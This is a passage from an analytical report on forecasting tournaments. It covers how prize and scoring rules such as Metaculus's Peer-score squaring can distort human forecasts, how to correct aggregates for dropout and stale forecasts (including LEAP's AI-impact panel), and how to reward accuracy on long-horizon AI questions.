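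The improvement is also very slow. With the same ten people, the best forecaster's expected lead over any one rival would reach two standard deviations only after about 26,000 questions. If the organiser compared Brier scores instead, and the gap on a single question had a standard deviation of 0.1, 16 questions would be enough. Lotteries therefore make more sense as a bonus on top of a participation fee than as a way to find the best forecaster. Monroe and colleagues report that organisers still rarely use them.

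### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus has chosen a compromise between a first prize and a lottery. From 2021 to March 2024, it based tournament prizes on the exponential of each forecaster's total score, so a modest lead in points could become a very large lead in money. In Metaculus's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain reports that one user sometimes won more than 90% of the pool, which discouraged people who fell behind early.

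Metaculus's current prize rule uses the *Peer score*, which measures how much better or worse a forecaster's logarithmic score is than the average of everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus adds up each person's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. In Sylvain's example, three forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 share $1,000 and receive $762, $190 and $48.

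Metaculus tested the change on past tournaments. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* reports that the top forecaster's average share of the prize would have fallen from 41% to 21%, while the top ten's combined share would have risen from 61% to 73%. Metaculus also considered paying in direct proportion to the total, but this gave everyone a very small share.

Metaculus says the squared rule is "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. The number of questions matters because an exaggerated forecast can gain points on a single question even though it loses points on average. Suppose a forecaster agrees with everyone else that an event is 70% likely. An honest report earns a Peer score of zero. Reporting 80% earns 13.4 points if the event happens and loses 40.5 if it doesn't, for an average loss of 2.8.

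For a forecaster with 600 points from other questions, this exaggeration lowers the expected square of the total by about 0.8%. For one with only 50 points, it raises the expected square by 13%, because squaring gives the possible gain more weight than the possible loss. Exaggerating stops helping at roughly 100 points, which a good forecaster averaging 20 per question reaches after about five questions. Someone whose total is near zero may still gain from a gamble, since a negative total carries no penalty.

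Related questions can weaken this protection, so Metaculus often gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the tournament. Its minimum prize may slightly encourage gambling. Since June 2025, tournaments have paid no prize below $50, so a forecaster on course for $45 has a reason to take a risk.

### Questions that can close early

A platform can also make a proper score improper by averaging it badly over time. Sempere and Lawsen found this fault on sites that used software from Cultivate Labs, including Good Judgment Open and Foretell, which later became RAND's platform. These sites averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question stayed open. If the event happened early, the whole score came from the few days before it.

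In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. Otherwise, the question resolves as "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecasts from those two weeks determine the entire score, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Let *x* be the probability a forecaster reports during the two weeks before changing it to zero. The expected score is

0.1(1 − *x*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *x*².

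This is lowest when *x* is about 0.74, so someone who believes 10% should report 74%. Questions about whether an AI company will release a model or a government will pass a law by a certain date often have this structure.

Fixing the weight of each day in advance solves this problem. If the two weeks count for 2/52 of the score in either case, 10% is again the best report. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced a change to how the platform treated early resolutions, and Metaculus now scores the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. People who correctly predict an early event may therefore get a surprisingly small score, and the platform has to explain why.

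There is little evidence that the flaw changed real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's forecast started suspiciously high. They don't think people did this deliberately, and a single case could also be an honest mistake. A comment by one of Foretell's top forecasters is more direct evidence of bad incentives. On a question about an antitrust lawsuit against a big technology company, he wrote that a "yes" would earn him many points soon, whereas a "no" could take five years, by which time he probably wouldn't care.

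Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the flaw and had raised it during IARPA's original tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule. The flaw may also have made extremizing look better than it was. In one example, where the true probability is 60%, reporting 75% instead of 60% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150 under the flawed rule but would worsen it from 0.240 to 0.263 under a proper rule. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the published results was small.

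### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

A ranking by average Brier score encourages people to skip hard questions. If a question has a true probability of 40%, even a forecaster who knows that probability exactly has an expected score of 0.24. Answering it would worsen the expected average of someone who currently averages 0.16. To protect their rank, that person should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, which includes many of the questions on which officials most need help.

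Scoring forecasters against the crowd reduces this problem but can discourage the people best able to answer questions about rare disasters from doing so. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, a forecaster who is certain it won't happen, and is right, can beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering such a question would lower a good forecaster's average.

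Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes the penalty for answering. On Metaculus, the forecaster in this example could gain about five Peer points, a small reward but more than the zero for skipping. Metaculus also found that adding easy questions would leave its prize shares unchanged, because Peer scores are zero when everyone gives the same answer. A forecaster who answers only half of a tournament's questions can expect about a quarter of the prize they would have won by answering all of them, down from 39% under the old rule.

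RAND's forecasting platform let people skip questions they felt unable to judge, and quit a question so that later days did not count towards their score (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024). The platform still ranked people by relative Brier score when it closed. Quitting is sensible for someone who no longer has time to follow a topic, but it also lets people abandon forecasts that are going badly.

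Rewarding people for every answer creates the opposite temptation, to copy the crowd on questions they know nothing about. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, someone who copies their mean of 53% gets a Brier score 0.062 lower (better) than the average of their three scores, whether or not the event happens. When many people copy, the pool looks more certain than it is, and its aggregate responds slowly to news because new forecasts repeat old ones. Lawsen, then one of Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the median. The pair also found at least one of the top ten did worse per question than the crowd. This suggests the old points system rewarded volume, but it doesn't show how many people copied.

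Metaculus has since made Peer and Baseline scores its main measures of accuracy. In many tournaments, it also hides the crowd's forecast when a question opens, and sometimes gives this period extra weight. People can't copy the crowd while its forecast is hidden, but they can as soon as it becomes visible. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* was stricter and counted only forecasts made by January 17 towards its ranking. This prevented people from winning by following later news more closely than others, but it also gave them no reason to update their forecasts for the rest of the year.

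### Withheld reasoning

Forecasters who share useful facts in a competition help their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. One top forecaster reported commenting less over time, particularly in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better not to share. But writing comments also takes time, and without comment rates from before the prizes, nobody can tell how much forecasters held back for strategic reasons.

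False information can do more damage. Sempere and Lawsen describe how, in 2017, a supposed polling firm published a survey showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought whoever was responsible cared more about fooling people than making money, but the case shows that one false report can move a forecast by 15 percentage points, at least briefly.

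Organisers can require people to explain their forecasts. RAND's platform asked for a rationale with each forecast and collected 183,752, enough for about 91% of forecasts. People can meet such a requirement without giving useful reasoning, so some organisers pay for quality. In a student contest with RAND, Metaculus (2025) set aside $3,000 of a $10,000 prize pool for comments, which judges chose partly for their usefulness to decision-makers. The Metaculus Cup also rewards its ten best comments, even if their predictions turn out to be wrong. These prizes encourage people to explain their forecasts, but someone with a good chance of winning the accuracy prize may still withhold their best evidence.

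Sempere and Lawsen propose paying each forecaster partly for the accuracy of the aggregate. Their formula is not quite proper, though they describe it that way, because a forecaster's own report moves the aggregate. If nine people say 50%, the tenth believes 70%, and the individual and group scores have equal weight, the tenth would do best to report about 72%. Calculating the aggregate without that person's forecast would fix this, and forecasters could then earn more from the group's accuracy only by sharing evidence. The total cost would depend on how well everyone forecast, which is awkward for a funder with a fixed budget.

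### Forecasting for a title

Changing the prize formula will not help much if people mainly want status. In 2021, people who made at least 100 forecasts on Good Judgment Open and ranked in the top 2% could be invited to become superforecasters, a title that can help a career. Someone just below that cut-off has the same reason to gamble as someone just short of winning a prize. People can also enter several competitions and publicise only their best result.

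Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but platforms rely heavily on recognition to keep their members. Metaculus awards medals to the top performers in every tournament, so forecasters still compete for rank even though Metaculus now divides prize money more evenly. A better approach may be to award titles only for records built over hundreds of questions, and to publish everyone's full record.

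Relative scores also reward sabotage. A forecaster could open extra accounts and use them to make bad forecasts, which would lower the average that everyone is compared with. Metaculus (2025) disqualifies anyone who enters a competition more than once.

### Testing for distortion

Organisers can look for most of these problems in their own records.

| Behaviour | Likely effect on the aggregate | What to check |
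|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating to win | Too extreme, especially if it is a median | Are forecasts more overconfident on questions with prizes? |
| Hedging by the leader | Too close to the existing consensus | Do leaders move towards the crowd after going ahead? |
| Exploiting early closure | Too high when a question opens | How often do events happen compared with the first weeks' forecasts? |
| Skipping questions | Few skilled forecasts on hard questions or rare events | Which questions do the best forecasters avoid? |
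| Copying the crowd | Too clustered and slow to change | How many forecasts match the crowd once it becomes visible? |
| Withholding evidence | Based on less information than the group has | Do people share fewer sources when there is a prize? |

These patterns can have innocent causes. Leaders may move towards the crowd because they have learned something from it, and overconfident people may sincerely believe their forecasts. Offering prizes on a random half of the questions gives a fairer test, but few AI tournaments have enough questions for it. If events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time without prizes and 70% with them, an organiser would need about 150 such forecasts in each half, all on separate questions, for the gap to reach two standard errors.

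A quicker way to measure distortion is to ask a random sample of entrants for the same forecasts again in a confidential survey that doesn't affect their rank. The organiser could pay each person a small amount based on their own Brier score, so that honesty is the best strategy. If people say 85% in the tournament and 70% in the survey on the same day, the organiser can measure the gap without waiting for the question to resolve.

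## Correcting the aggregate for dropout and stale forecasts

The aggregate can move because people leave, join or stop updating, even when every forecaster reports honestly. An organiser who keeps the individual forecasts can measure part of this effect exactly. The rest depends on what the missing people believe now, which the organiser can only estimate or bound.

### Separating revision from turnover

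Suppose 100 people forecast whether AI will cause a certain kind of accident by 2030. Sixty say 10% and forty say 40%, so the mean is 22% and the median is 10%. Thirty of the people who said 10% then leave. The mean rises to 27% and the median to 40%, although nobody has changed their forecast.

The median stays at 10% through the first 19 departures, then jumps to 25% with the twentieth and 40% with the twenty-first. A median limits the effect of a few outliers but gives little protection when a pool has two camps of similar size and one is shrinking.

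A simple identity separates changes of mind from turnover. Let A₁ and A₂ be the means of everyone who forecast at the first and second dates. Let S₁ and S₂ be the means, at the same two dates, of the stayers, who forecast both times. Then

A₂ − A₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + (S₁ − A₁) + (A₂ − S₂).

The three brackets are the stayers' revision, the effect of exit and the effect of entry. The effect of exit is the share of the original group that left times the gap between the stayers' and the leavers' first forecasts. In the example, this is 0.3 × (27.1 − 10) = 5.1 points, the whole rise. The effect of entry is the share of newcomers in the current group times the gap between their forecasts and the stayers' current ones.

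Now suppose that the stayers also raise their forecasts by two points on average, and that 30 newcomers join who average 50%.

| Part of the change | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by stayers | 29.1 − 27.1 | +2.0 |
| Exit | 27.1 − 22.0 | +5.1 |
| Entry | 35.4 − 29.1 | +6.3 |
| Total | 35.4 − 22.0 | +13.4 |

The published mean has risen from 22% to 35.4%, but only two of those 13.4 points came from forecasters changing their minds. The pool still has 100 members, so the headcount does not show what caused the rest of the rise.

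### Why forecasts go missing

The right correction depends on why people left. In *random dropout*, people leave for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, such as illness or a changed email address. Those who remain are a smaller sample of the same group, so the aggregate becomes noisier but not biased.

Sometimes recorded traits explain the dropout. For example, academics might leave more often than company staff because of their teaching. If academics who leave hold the same views as academics who stay, the organiser can correct for the loss by giving the remaining academics more weight.

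The hardest case is dropout that depends on the belief itself. Just as sceptics may decline an invitation, a member who comes to think that AI progress has stalled may stop answering without reporting the new belief, so the organiser never sees it. Statisticians call these three cases "missing completely at random", "missing at random" and "missing not at random". The second term is confusing, since academics who leave because of teaching are not leaving at random in the ordinary sense.

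A person's last forecast is a recorded trait, and often the most useful one. The organiser can see if people left because they had always given low probabilities, and adjust for it. But the records would look the same if those people had left because they had recently changed their minds and not entered a new forecast.

| Why people leave | Matched panel | Reweighting | Modelling missing forecasts | Worst-case bounds |
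|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Estimates the whole group's change | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, but can reduce noise | Valid but wide |
| Recorded traits | Misleads if people with different traits revise differently | Works if it uses the right traits | Works if the model is right | Valid but wide |
| Current belief | Can mislead | Can mislead | Can mislead | Valid but wide |

### Matched panels and reweighting

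A *matched panel* contains only the people who forecast at both dates, so the change in its forecast is the revision term in the formula. In the example, those 70 people raised their forecasts by two points, regardless of why the others left. This figure also estimates the change for the whole original group if those who left would have raised their forecasts by the same amount, even if their first forecasts differed from those of the 70.

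A matched panel is less useful for estimating the level of opinion. The 70 stayers now average 29%, but the original 100 probably average less, since most of the people who left had said 10%. The panel also shrinks as the surveys being compared get further apart. An organiser can instead match each survey with the next and add up the revisions. This keeps more people in each comparison, but the total doesn't describe any fixed group.

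Reweighting aims to recover the level. Each person who stays gets a weight of

1 / (probability that someone with the same traits stays).

Half of the people who said 10% stayed, so each remaining forecaster in that group gets a weight of 2. Everyone who said 40% stayed, so each gets a weight of 1. Before any revisions, the weighted mean is (60 × 10% + 40 × 40%) / 100 = 22%, which matches the original figure.

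Weighting works only if the people who left still believe what they used to. Suppose they had moved from 10% to 60% before leaving. The original group's true mean would then be 37%, but the weighted mean would still be 22%, because the remaining forecasters who stand in for them hadn't changed their forecasts.

Large weights also make the result depend on very few people. With 30 people at a weight of 2 and 40 at a weight of 1, the sample is about as informative as 63 equally weighted people. If only three of the 60 had stayed, each would need a weight of 20, and the sample would be only about as informative as eight. LEAP's entry weights correct only for who accepted the first invitation, so its organisers would have to correct for later dropout by calculating new weights from the record of who stayed.

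### Filling in missing forecasts

Another approach estimates what each missing person would have said. Bürgi (2023), in *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters*, derives a rule based on how far the person used to be from the average:

missing forecast = current average + β × (last forecast − average at that time).

If β is 1, the person stays as far from the average as before, and if it is 0, the person has joined the average. The organiser estimates β from periods when people did answer.

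The two averages have to cover the same people. In the example, a leaver who said 10% was 17.1 points below the stayers' first average of 27.1%. The stayers now average 29.1%, so a β of 0.8 gives 29.1 − 0.8 × 17.1 = 15.4%. If all 30 leavers get this value, the original group's mean is about 25%. Using the published averages of 22% and 35.4% would instead give each leaver 25.8%, because it would treat the effects of people leaving and joining as news that had moved everyone.

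Bürgi tested the rule on 50 quarters of forecasts by 75 economists in a Bloomberg survey. He deleted 10% of the responses at random, filled the gaps by several methods and compared the filled-in values with the economists' actual forecasts. He repeated this 100 times. The table gives the typical error for forecasts of US economic growth, in percentage points.

| How the gap was filled | Current quarter | Two quarters ahead |
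|---|---|---|
| Average of all forecasters | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| The person's previous forecast | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Bürgi's rule | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The previous forecast was the worst substitute for a missing forecast of the current quarter, when new data arrive quickly, but it was a better substitute than the average for forecasts two quarters ahead. Similarly, an old forecast about AI in 2040 may remain a fair guide to its author's views for some time, but one about next month's model release probably won't.

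The rule's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. It couldn't fill about a quarter of the gaps, because the forecaster had no forecast from the previous survey. Filling those gaps with the average raised the rule's error to 0.20 for the current quarter and 0.19 for two quarters ahead. The choice of method also made little difference to the accuracy of the combined forecasts, although Bürgi had only ten quarters to test this on.

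More importantly, these deletions were random. In a second test, Bürgi filled the survey with randomly drawn forecasts, then deleted some to match the survey's real pattern of gaps. Neither test shows how the methods perform when people leave because of what they believe.

Bürgi also found 31 close matches between forecasters in the Bloomberg survey and those in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. People who skip one survey have often answered another. AI forecasters also use more than one platform, so an organiser could ask members for permission to look up their public forecasts elsewhere if they stop responding.

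### Bounds on what the missing people believe

An organiser who doesn't want to assume anything about the leavers can still calculate the range in which the true mean must lie. In the first version of the example, 30 people left and nobody else revised. The mean of the original 100 is 19% if all 30 now believe 0%, and 49% if they all believe 100%.

For probabilities, the distance between the bounds always equals the share of people missing. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lost 51% of its experts, so the bounds on the original experts' mean would be 51 percentage points apart on every question. Bounds this wide rule out very little, but they show how much a precise-looking average depends on assumptions about the people who left.

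A modest assumption can narrow the worst-case bounds considerably. *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?* (Clements, 2021) describes an approach by Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who assume that the leavers' revisions fell within the range of revisions among people who answered both times. Suppose the stayers' revisions ranged from a fall of five points to a rise of ten, with an average rise of two. The leavers, who last said 10%, would now forecast between 5% and 20%. The original group's mean would be between 21.9% and 26.4%, compared with 20.4% to 50.4% under the worst-case assumption.

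The original mean was 22%, so the organiser could say that the group's average had probably risen, by up to 4.4 points, though it might have fallen very slightly. But the narrower bounds fail if people leave because they have changed their minds dramatically, since the organiser then cannot see the most extreme revisions.

### Turnover in economic panels

The best evidence on turnover comes from surveys of economists, which have run for decades and ask about outcomes that become known within months. The main American one, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, began in 1968 and asks about growth, inflation and other variables every quarter. Bürgi counts almost 450 contributors over its first 210 quarters, with an average of 19 forecasts each. Forty-nine people contributed in 2020, and on average they missed about one survey in four.

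Permanent departures are much rarer than missed surveys. Clements found that between 1991 and 2014 an average survey had about 39 respondents, of whom 1.4 were new and 1.4 were answering for the last time. About 3.6% of respondents therefore left each quarter, close to the share LEAP has been losing each month. Newcomers tended to arrive in batches, so their effect could be negligible for several years and then appear all at once.

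Engelberg, Manski and Williams documented this problem in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*. They warned against treating the survey's average as a single opinion changing over time, and recommended following individual forecasters instead. For example, nearly all the economists who answered the surveys both before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 lowered their central estimate of that year's growth. Some became more certain and others less, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

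Clements reports that Engelberg and colleagues would accept ignoring turnover if organisers recruited at random from a stable population and participation were unrelated to beliefs, but they knew of no evidence for either assumption. Clements cites some evidence against the second from research on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, where response rates appear to fall when economic uncertainty rises, perhaps because forecasting then takes more work. If the same happens in AI panels, the least certain people may skip the survey just after a surprising new model comes out, and the panel would look more confident than it is.

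Newcomers can also affect how confident a panel appears. In the American survey, economists also report probabilities for different ranges of growth and inflation. Clements found that newcomers spread their probabilities more widely than experienced members in most quarters of the year. A large intake could therefore make a panel look less certain even if no existing member's confidence had fallen.

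*Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2008) examined how turnover affects methods that weight forecasters by their records. In the same American survey, frequent participants who answered one quarter had an 84% chance of answering the next, while infrequent participants who missed one quarter had a 97% chance of missing the next. Any two forecasters may therefore have answered few of the same surveys, and sophisticated weighting methods need that overlap to estimate whose errors tend to offset whose.

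In simulations with this pattern of absences, the regression methods had to fall back on a plain average about a third of the time, because too few forecasters had long enough overlapping records. They also discarded forecasts from people who answered irregularly. On real forecasts of 14 economic variables, most methods did worse than the plain average.

The main exception was a correction to the average itself:

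corrected forecast = α + β × average forecast.

The organiser estimates α and β by comparing past averages with what happened. If the average has been one percentage point too high for years, for example, β can be 1 and α can be −1. The method needs only these two estimates, however many forecasters join or leave. Capistrán and Timmermann found that it improved on the plain average for around half of the variables. They used 30 past forecasts to make the first estimates, which is feasible for quarterly inflation but impossible for a question about AI in 2050. The correction would also be wrong if the forecasters who caused the bias had since left.

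### When losing weak forecasters helps

Turnover can improve an aggregate's accuracy while making it a worse summary of what the original group believes. In the example, the mean rose from 22% to 27% when 30 people left. That change improved the expected Brier score by about 0.016 if the true chance was 40%, but worsened it by about 0.015 if the true chance was 10%. In both cases, the new mean overstates the original 100 people's average forecast by five points.

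Losing weak forecasters may help an official who wants the most accurate forecast, but finding out how AI experts see a risk requires the weak forecasters' views too. A panel recruited to represent a profession should therefore not cite its remaining members' better accuracy as evidence that it still represents that profession.

Losing the least accurate forecaster can make the aggregate less accurate, because that person's error may offset the others'. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%, two people forecast 20% and one forecasts 60%. The third person has the largest error, but the mean is 33%, only three points too high. If that person leaves, the mean falls to 20%, which is ten points too low.

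It is also unclear whether weak forecasters are the ones who leave. Among economists with at least ten forecasts, Capistrán and Timmermann found a significant link between past errors and leaving for only a few variables, and often the accurate forecasters were more likely to leave. Clements found that people making their last forecast had an average squared error about 50% higher than the baseline for current-quarter economic growth, but no higher for inflation.

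Clements suggests that people who plan to leave may put in less effort, so their poor final forecasts do not prove that they lacked skill. Some members whom organisers consider dropping after a bad spell may only need a break or a shorter survey.

### Stale forecasts

People can also stop updating their forecasts without withdrawing them. Suppose that in January ten people give a 20% chance that a government will pass an AI law by the end of the year. In June the ruling party unexpectedly backs the bill. Three people return and raise their forecasts to 60%, but the other seven don't visit the site. The mean rises to 32%, and the median stays at 20%.

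The seven old forecasts are probably *stale*, meaning they still count although the forecasters have stopped updating them. But the organiser can't be sure that all seven forecasters would have moved to 60%. Some may have read the news and decided that the bill would fail anyway. If the organiser assumes nothing about their current beliefs, the group's mean could be anywhere from 18% to 88%.

A forecast can become stale even when there is no news. If an event has a 30% chance of happening within 12 months and is equally likely at any time, the chance should fall to about 16% after six months in which it hasn't happened. Leaving the forecast at 30% implies that the event is more likely per month than the forecaster first thought. Forecasts with distant deadlines lose accuracy this way much more slowly.

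Recency weighting reduces the influence of old forecasts without removing them. Suppose a forecast loses half its weight every month. After five months, each January forecast has a weight of 1/32, and the seven together have about 0.22 times the weight of one new forecast. Weighting raises the mean from 32% to 57%, and the weighted median is 60%.

That is an improvement if the seven haven't heard the news. But the calculation would also give 57% if there had been no news and three new, more optimistic people had joined. Recency weighting makes the aggregate respond faster both to evidence and to changes in who is forecasting, so an organiser who uses it needs the decomposition even more.

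A forum post, *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, looked for signs that stale forecasts delay the platform's aggregate. If they do, a rise on one day should tend to be followed by another as more people catch up with the news. On the largest questions, successive changes were slightly correlated, at about 0.1 as estimated by eye. With that correlation, a five-point rise would be followed by a further rise of only half a point on average.

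On questions with fewer forecasts, the aggregate tended to move back after a change instead. This is probably noise, since one new forecaster can move a small group's aggregate until others respond. The noise could also hide a delay caused by stale forecasts, so these questions don't show that stale forecasts are harmless.

### Renewing and withdrawing old forecasts

Metaculus lets people *reaffirm* a forecast, which records the same number again with a new date. Its feed can list a member's oldest forecasts first, and Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* presented this as a way to find forecasts that need attention. Reaffirming resolves the ambiguity in the January example, since the organiser then knows the person has looked again and still says 20%, but it only works if people come back.

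Under automatic withdrawal, the platform removes a forecast from the aggregate after a period without renewal, as if its author had withdrawn it. Metaculus announced important changes to its system in June 2025. The announcement drew 70 comments, nearly twice as many as any other of the 30 items on the platform's news page between February and October that year. People were strongly interested, although they may have been asking questions as well as objecting.

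Forecasters have reasons to object to automatic withdrawal. On Metaculus, someone whose forecast is withdrawn earns no further points on that question until they forecast again. In the platform's own five-day example, a forecaster who gives 60% to an event that happens earns five points a day on one of its scores. If they withdraw after the third day, they end with 15 points instead of 25. When withdrawal is automatic, someone who made a good long-range forecast and saw no reason to change it loses part of the reward, while someone with a bad forecast avoids further losses.

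Withdrawing old forecasts can also bias the aggregate. In the January example, removing the seven old forecasts raises the mean from 32% to 60%. This is right if all seven would have agreed with the three who returned, but people who were impressed by the news may have been more likely to return. The longer a question stays open, the more its aggregate would depend on people who enjoy revisiting it.

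A single time limit on forecasts would suit few questions. A forecast made last week may be out of date if the vote it predicts is tomorrow, but a year-old forecast about 2050 may still be a considered view. Organisers could set the limit as a share of the time remaining and warn members before their forecasts expire. They could also ask a random sample of inactive members to forecast again. If most of them confirm their old numbers, the platform can safely keep old forecasts for longer.

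### LEAP's forecasts of AI's impact

LEAP has published a matched comparison for one AI question. In the first survey and again in the eighth, nine months later, panelists forecast how much AI will affect society by 2040. They used statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

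Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, which gives an expected level. Someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both surveys.

| Group | First survey | Eighth survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

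A rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The same people answered both times, so new members cannot explain the rise. The gap between experts and superforecasters also fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters in the comparison, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. Of those who moved by more than one level, about 40 (15% of the total) moved up and 29 (11%) moved down. Chance alone could produce that difference, so the rise in the average depends largely on many smaller revisions. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, though some of them may have moved down from level 9.

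The comparison doesn't show how much turnover affected LEAP's full averages, because the institute's account doesn't give the first survey's average for all respondents, including those who later left. But we can still calculate how differently the missing experts would have had to forecast to cancel the rise.

At most 339 experts completed the first survey. If all 60 superforecasters were among the 264 people in the comparison, the other 204 were experts, so up to 135 experts could be missing. For the original experts' average not to have risen, the missing ones would need to have lowered their forecasts by about

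(204 × 0.20) / 135 = 0.30 levels.

This is possible, since many of the people who stayed did lower their forecasts. But the missing experts' forecasts would have had to fall, on average, 1.5 times as far as the other experts' rose, during a period when all three groups in the panel moved up. The superforecasters' rise is harder to cancel, because if 90% of them stayed, the other 10% would have had to lower their forecasts by an average of 3.5 levels.

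A matched panel also cannot separate the effect of events from the effect of taking part. By the eighth survey, its members had spent months answering questions about AI, and some may have revised their forecasts because taking part led them to read and think more about it. LEAP could check this by comparing their forecasts with those of newly recruited experts from the same list. If the two groups gave similar forecasts, participation would be a less likely explanation for the revisions.

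### AI timelines on open platforms

The same method applies to forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, which platforms usually summarise by a median year. The formula still adds up with medians in place of means, but the shortcuts that use the shares of leavers and newcomers no longer work. Suppose a platform's median moves from 2040 to 2033, while the median of the people who forecast at both dates moves from 2038 to 2036. Revision then accounts for two years of the change, exit for two and entry for three, so five of the seven years come from turnover.

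On an open platform, a person can have a forecast in the aggregate at both dates without having looked at the question in between. Counting that person as a stayer would add a revision of zero and make opinion look more stable than it is. Counting only people who changed their forecasts would make opinion look too changeable. The matched panel should therefore contain everyone who made, revised or reaffirmed a forecast close to each of the two dates. An outsider who has only the published median cannot make this selection, so the platform would have to publish the breakdown or release the individual forecasts without names.

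## Rewarding accuracy when the answer is years away

Correcting for turnover shows what a group believes about AI in 2040, but not whether its members thought hard about their forecasts. An accuracy bonus can encourage careful thought if members expect to receive it soon. When a question won't resolve for years, the organiser must either ask them to wait for the bonus or base it on a proxy for accuracy.

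### What a payment in 2040 is worth today

Suppose a platform promises $1,000 to anyone whose forecast about 2040 turns out to be accurate enough. The payment is 14 years away. Someone who discounts future money by 5% a year would value it at $505 today. If the platform also has a 5% chance each year of closing without paying, the value falls to

$1,000 × (0.95 / 1.05)¹⁴ ≈ $246.

Ten hours of research might raise the forecaster's chance of earning the bonus from 50% to 60%. That improvement is worth about $25 today, or $2.50 an hour, compared with $10 an hour if the platform paid next month. The assumed 5% annual risk of closure may be too low. RAND's platform closed after seven seasons, and if platforms typically last about seven years, the risk is around 14% a year. At that rate, the bonus is worth $61 today, and the research pays 61 cents an hour.

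An organiser could put the prize money in a trust that would continue if the platform closed. This would bring the value back up to $505 but wouldn't shorten the wait.

Discounting alone does not make a proper scoring rule improper. It shrinks every possible payment by the same proportion, so honesty is still the best policy, but there is little reason to do any work. Honesty stops paying when the outcome affects the chance of payment. Let *p* be the forecaster's belief, *s*₁ the chance of payment if the event happens and *s*₀ the chance if it doesn't. With a bonus based on the Brier score, the best report is

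*p s*₁ / (*p s*₁ + (1 − *p*) *s*₀).

A forecaster who thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and who expects a 20% chance of being paid if it happens and a 50% chance if it doesn't, would maximize their expected prize by reporting about 4%. If nobody could collect the money after a catastrophe, the best report would be zero. A distant cash prize is therefore a bad way to learn about the worst risks from AI, even if forecasters are patient.

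### Near-term questions as stand-ins

The simplest alternative is to pay for accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two and have some bearing on the distant one. An organiser interested in AI risk in 2050 might ask how well AI will do on a coding test by December. Forecasters get feedback and money quickly, and the organiser can score them against what happened. But the organiser has to assume that people who are right about the coding test are also right about what its result implies for 2050.

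According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in LEAP gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. In 2030 the organisers can check how fast AI progressed, but they still won't know whether the estimate for that pace was sensible. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes stand-ins for long-run outcomes as hard to find, and recommends also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

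Near-term questions can also fail to expose a shared mistake about the later steps. Suppose everyone in a pool assumes that higher AI test scores will quickly transform the economy. The people who predict test scores best will earn the bonuses even if that assumption is wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of events. Test scores rose much faster than most people expected but, as most forecasters had predicted, large effects on GDP and employment had not appeared. Organisers should therefore include near-term questions about jobs, accidents and laws as well as test scores.

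### Predicting another group's forecast

In *reciprocal scoring*, people earn money for predicting what another group will forecast, so the organiser can pay them as soon as both groups have answered. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* to divide people with strong forecasting records into independent groups and reward each person for being close to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly should try to estimate the truth, because that is also the best guess at the other group's answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

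Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can also make careless answers stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize only when all three answers match, nobody gains by changing their answer alone once all three agree, even if they agree on zero. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

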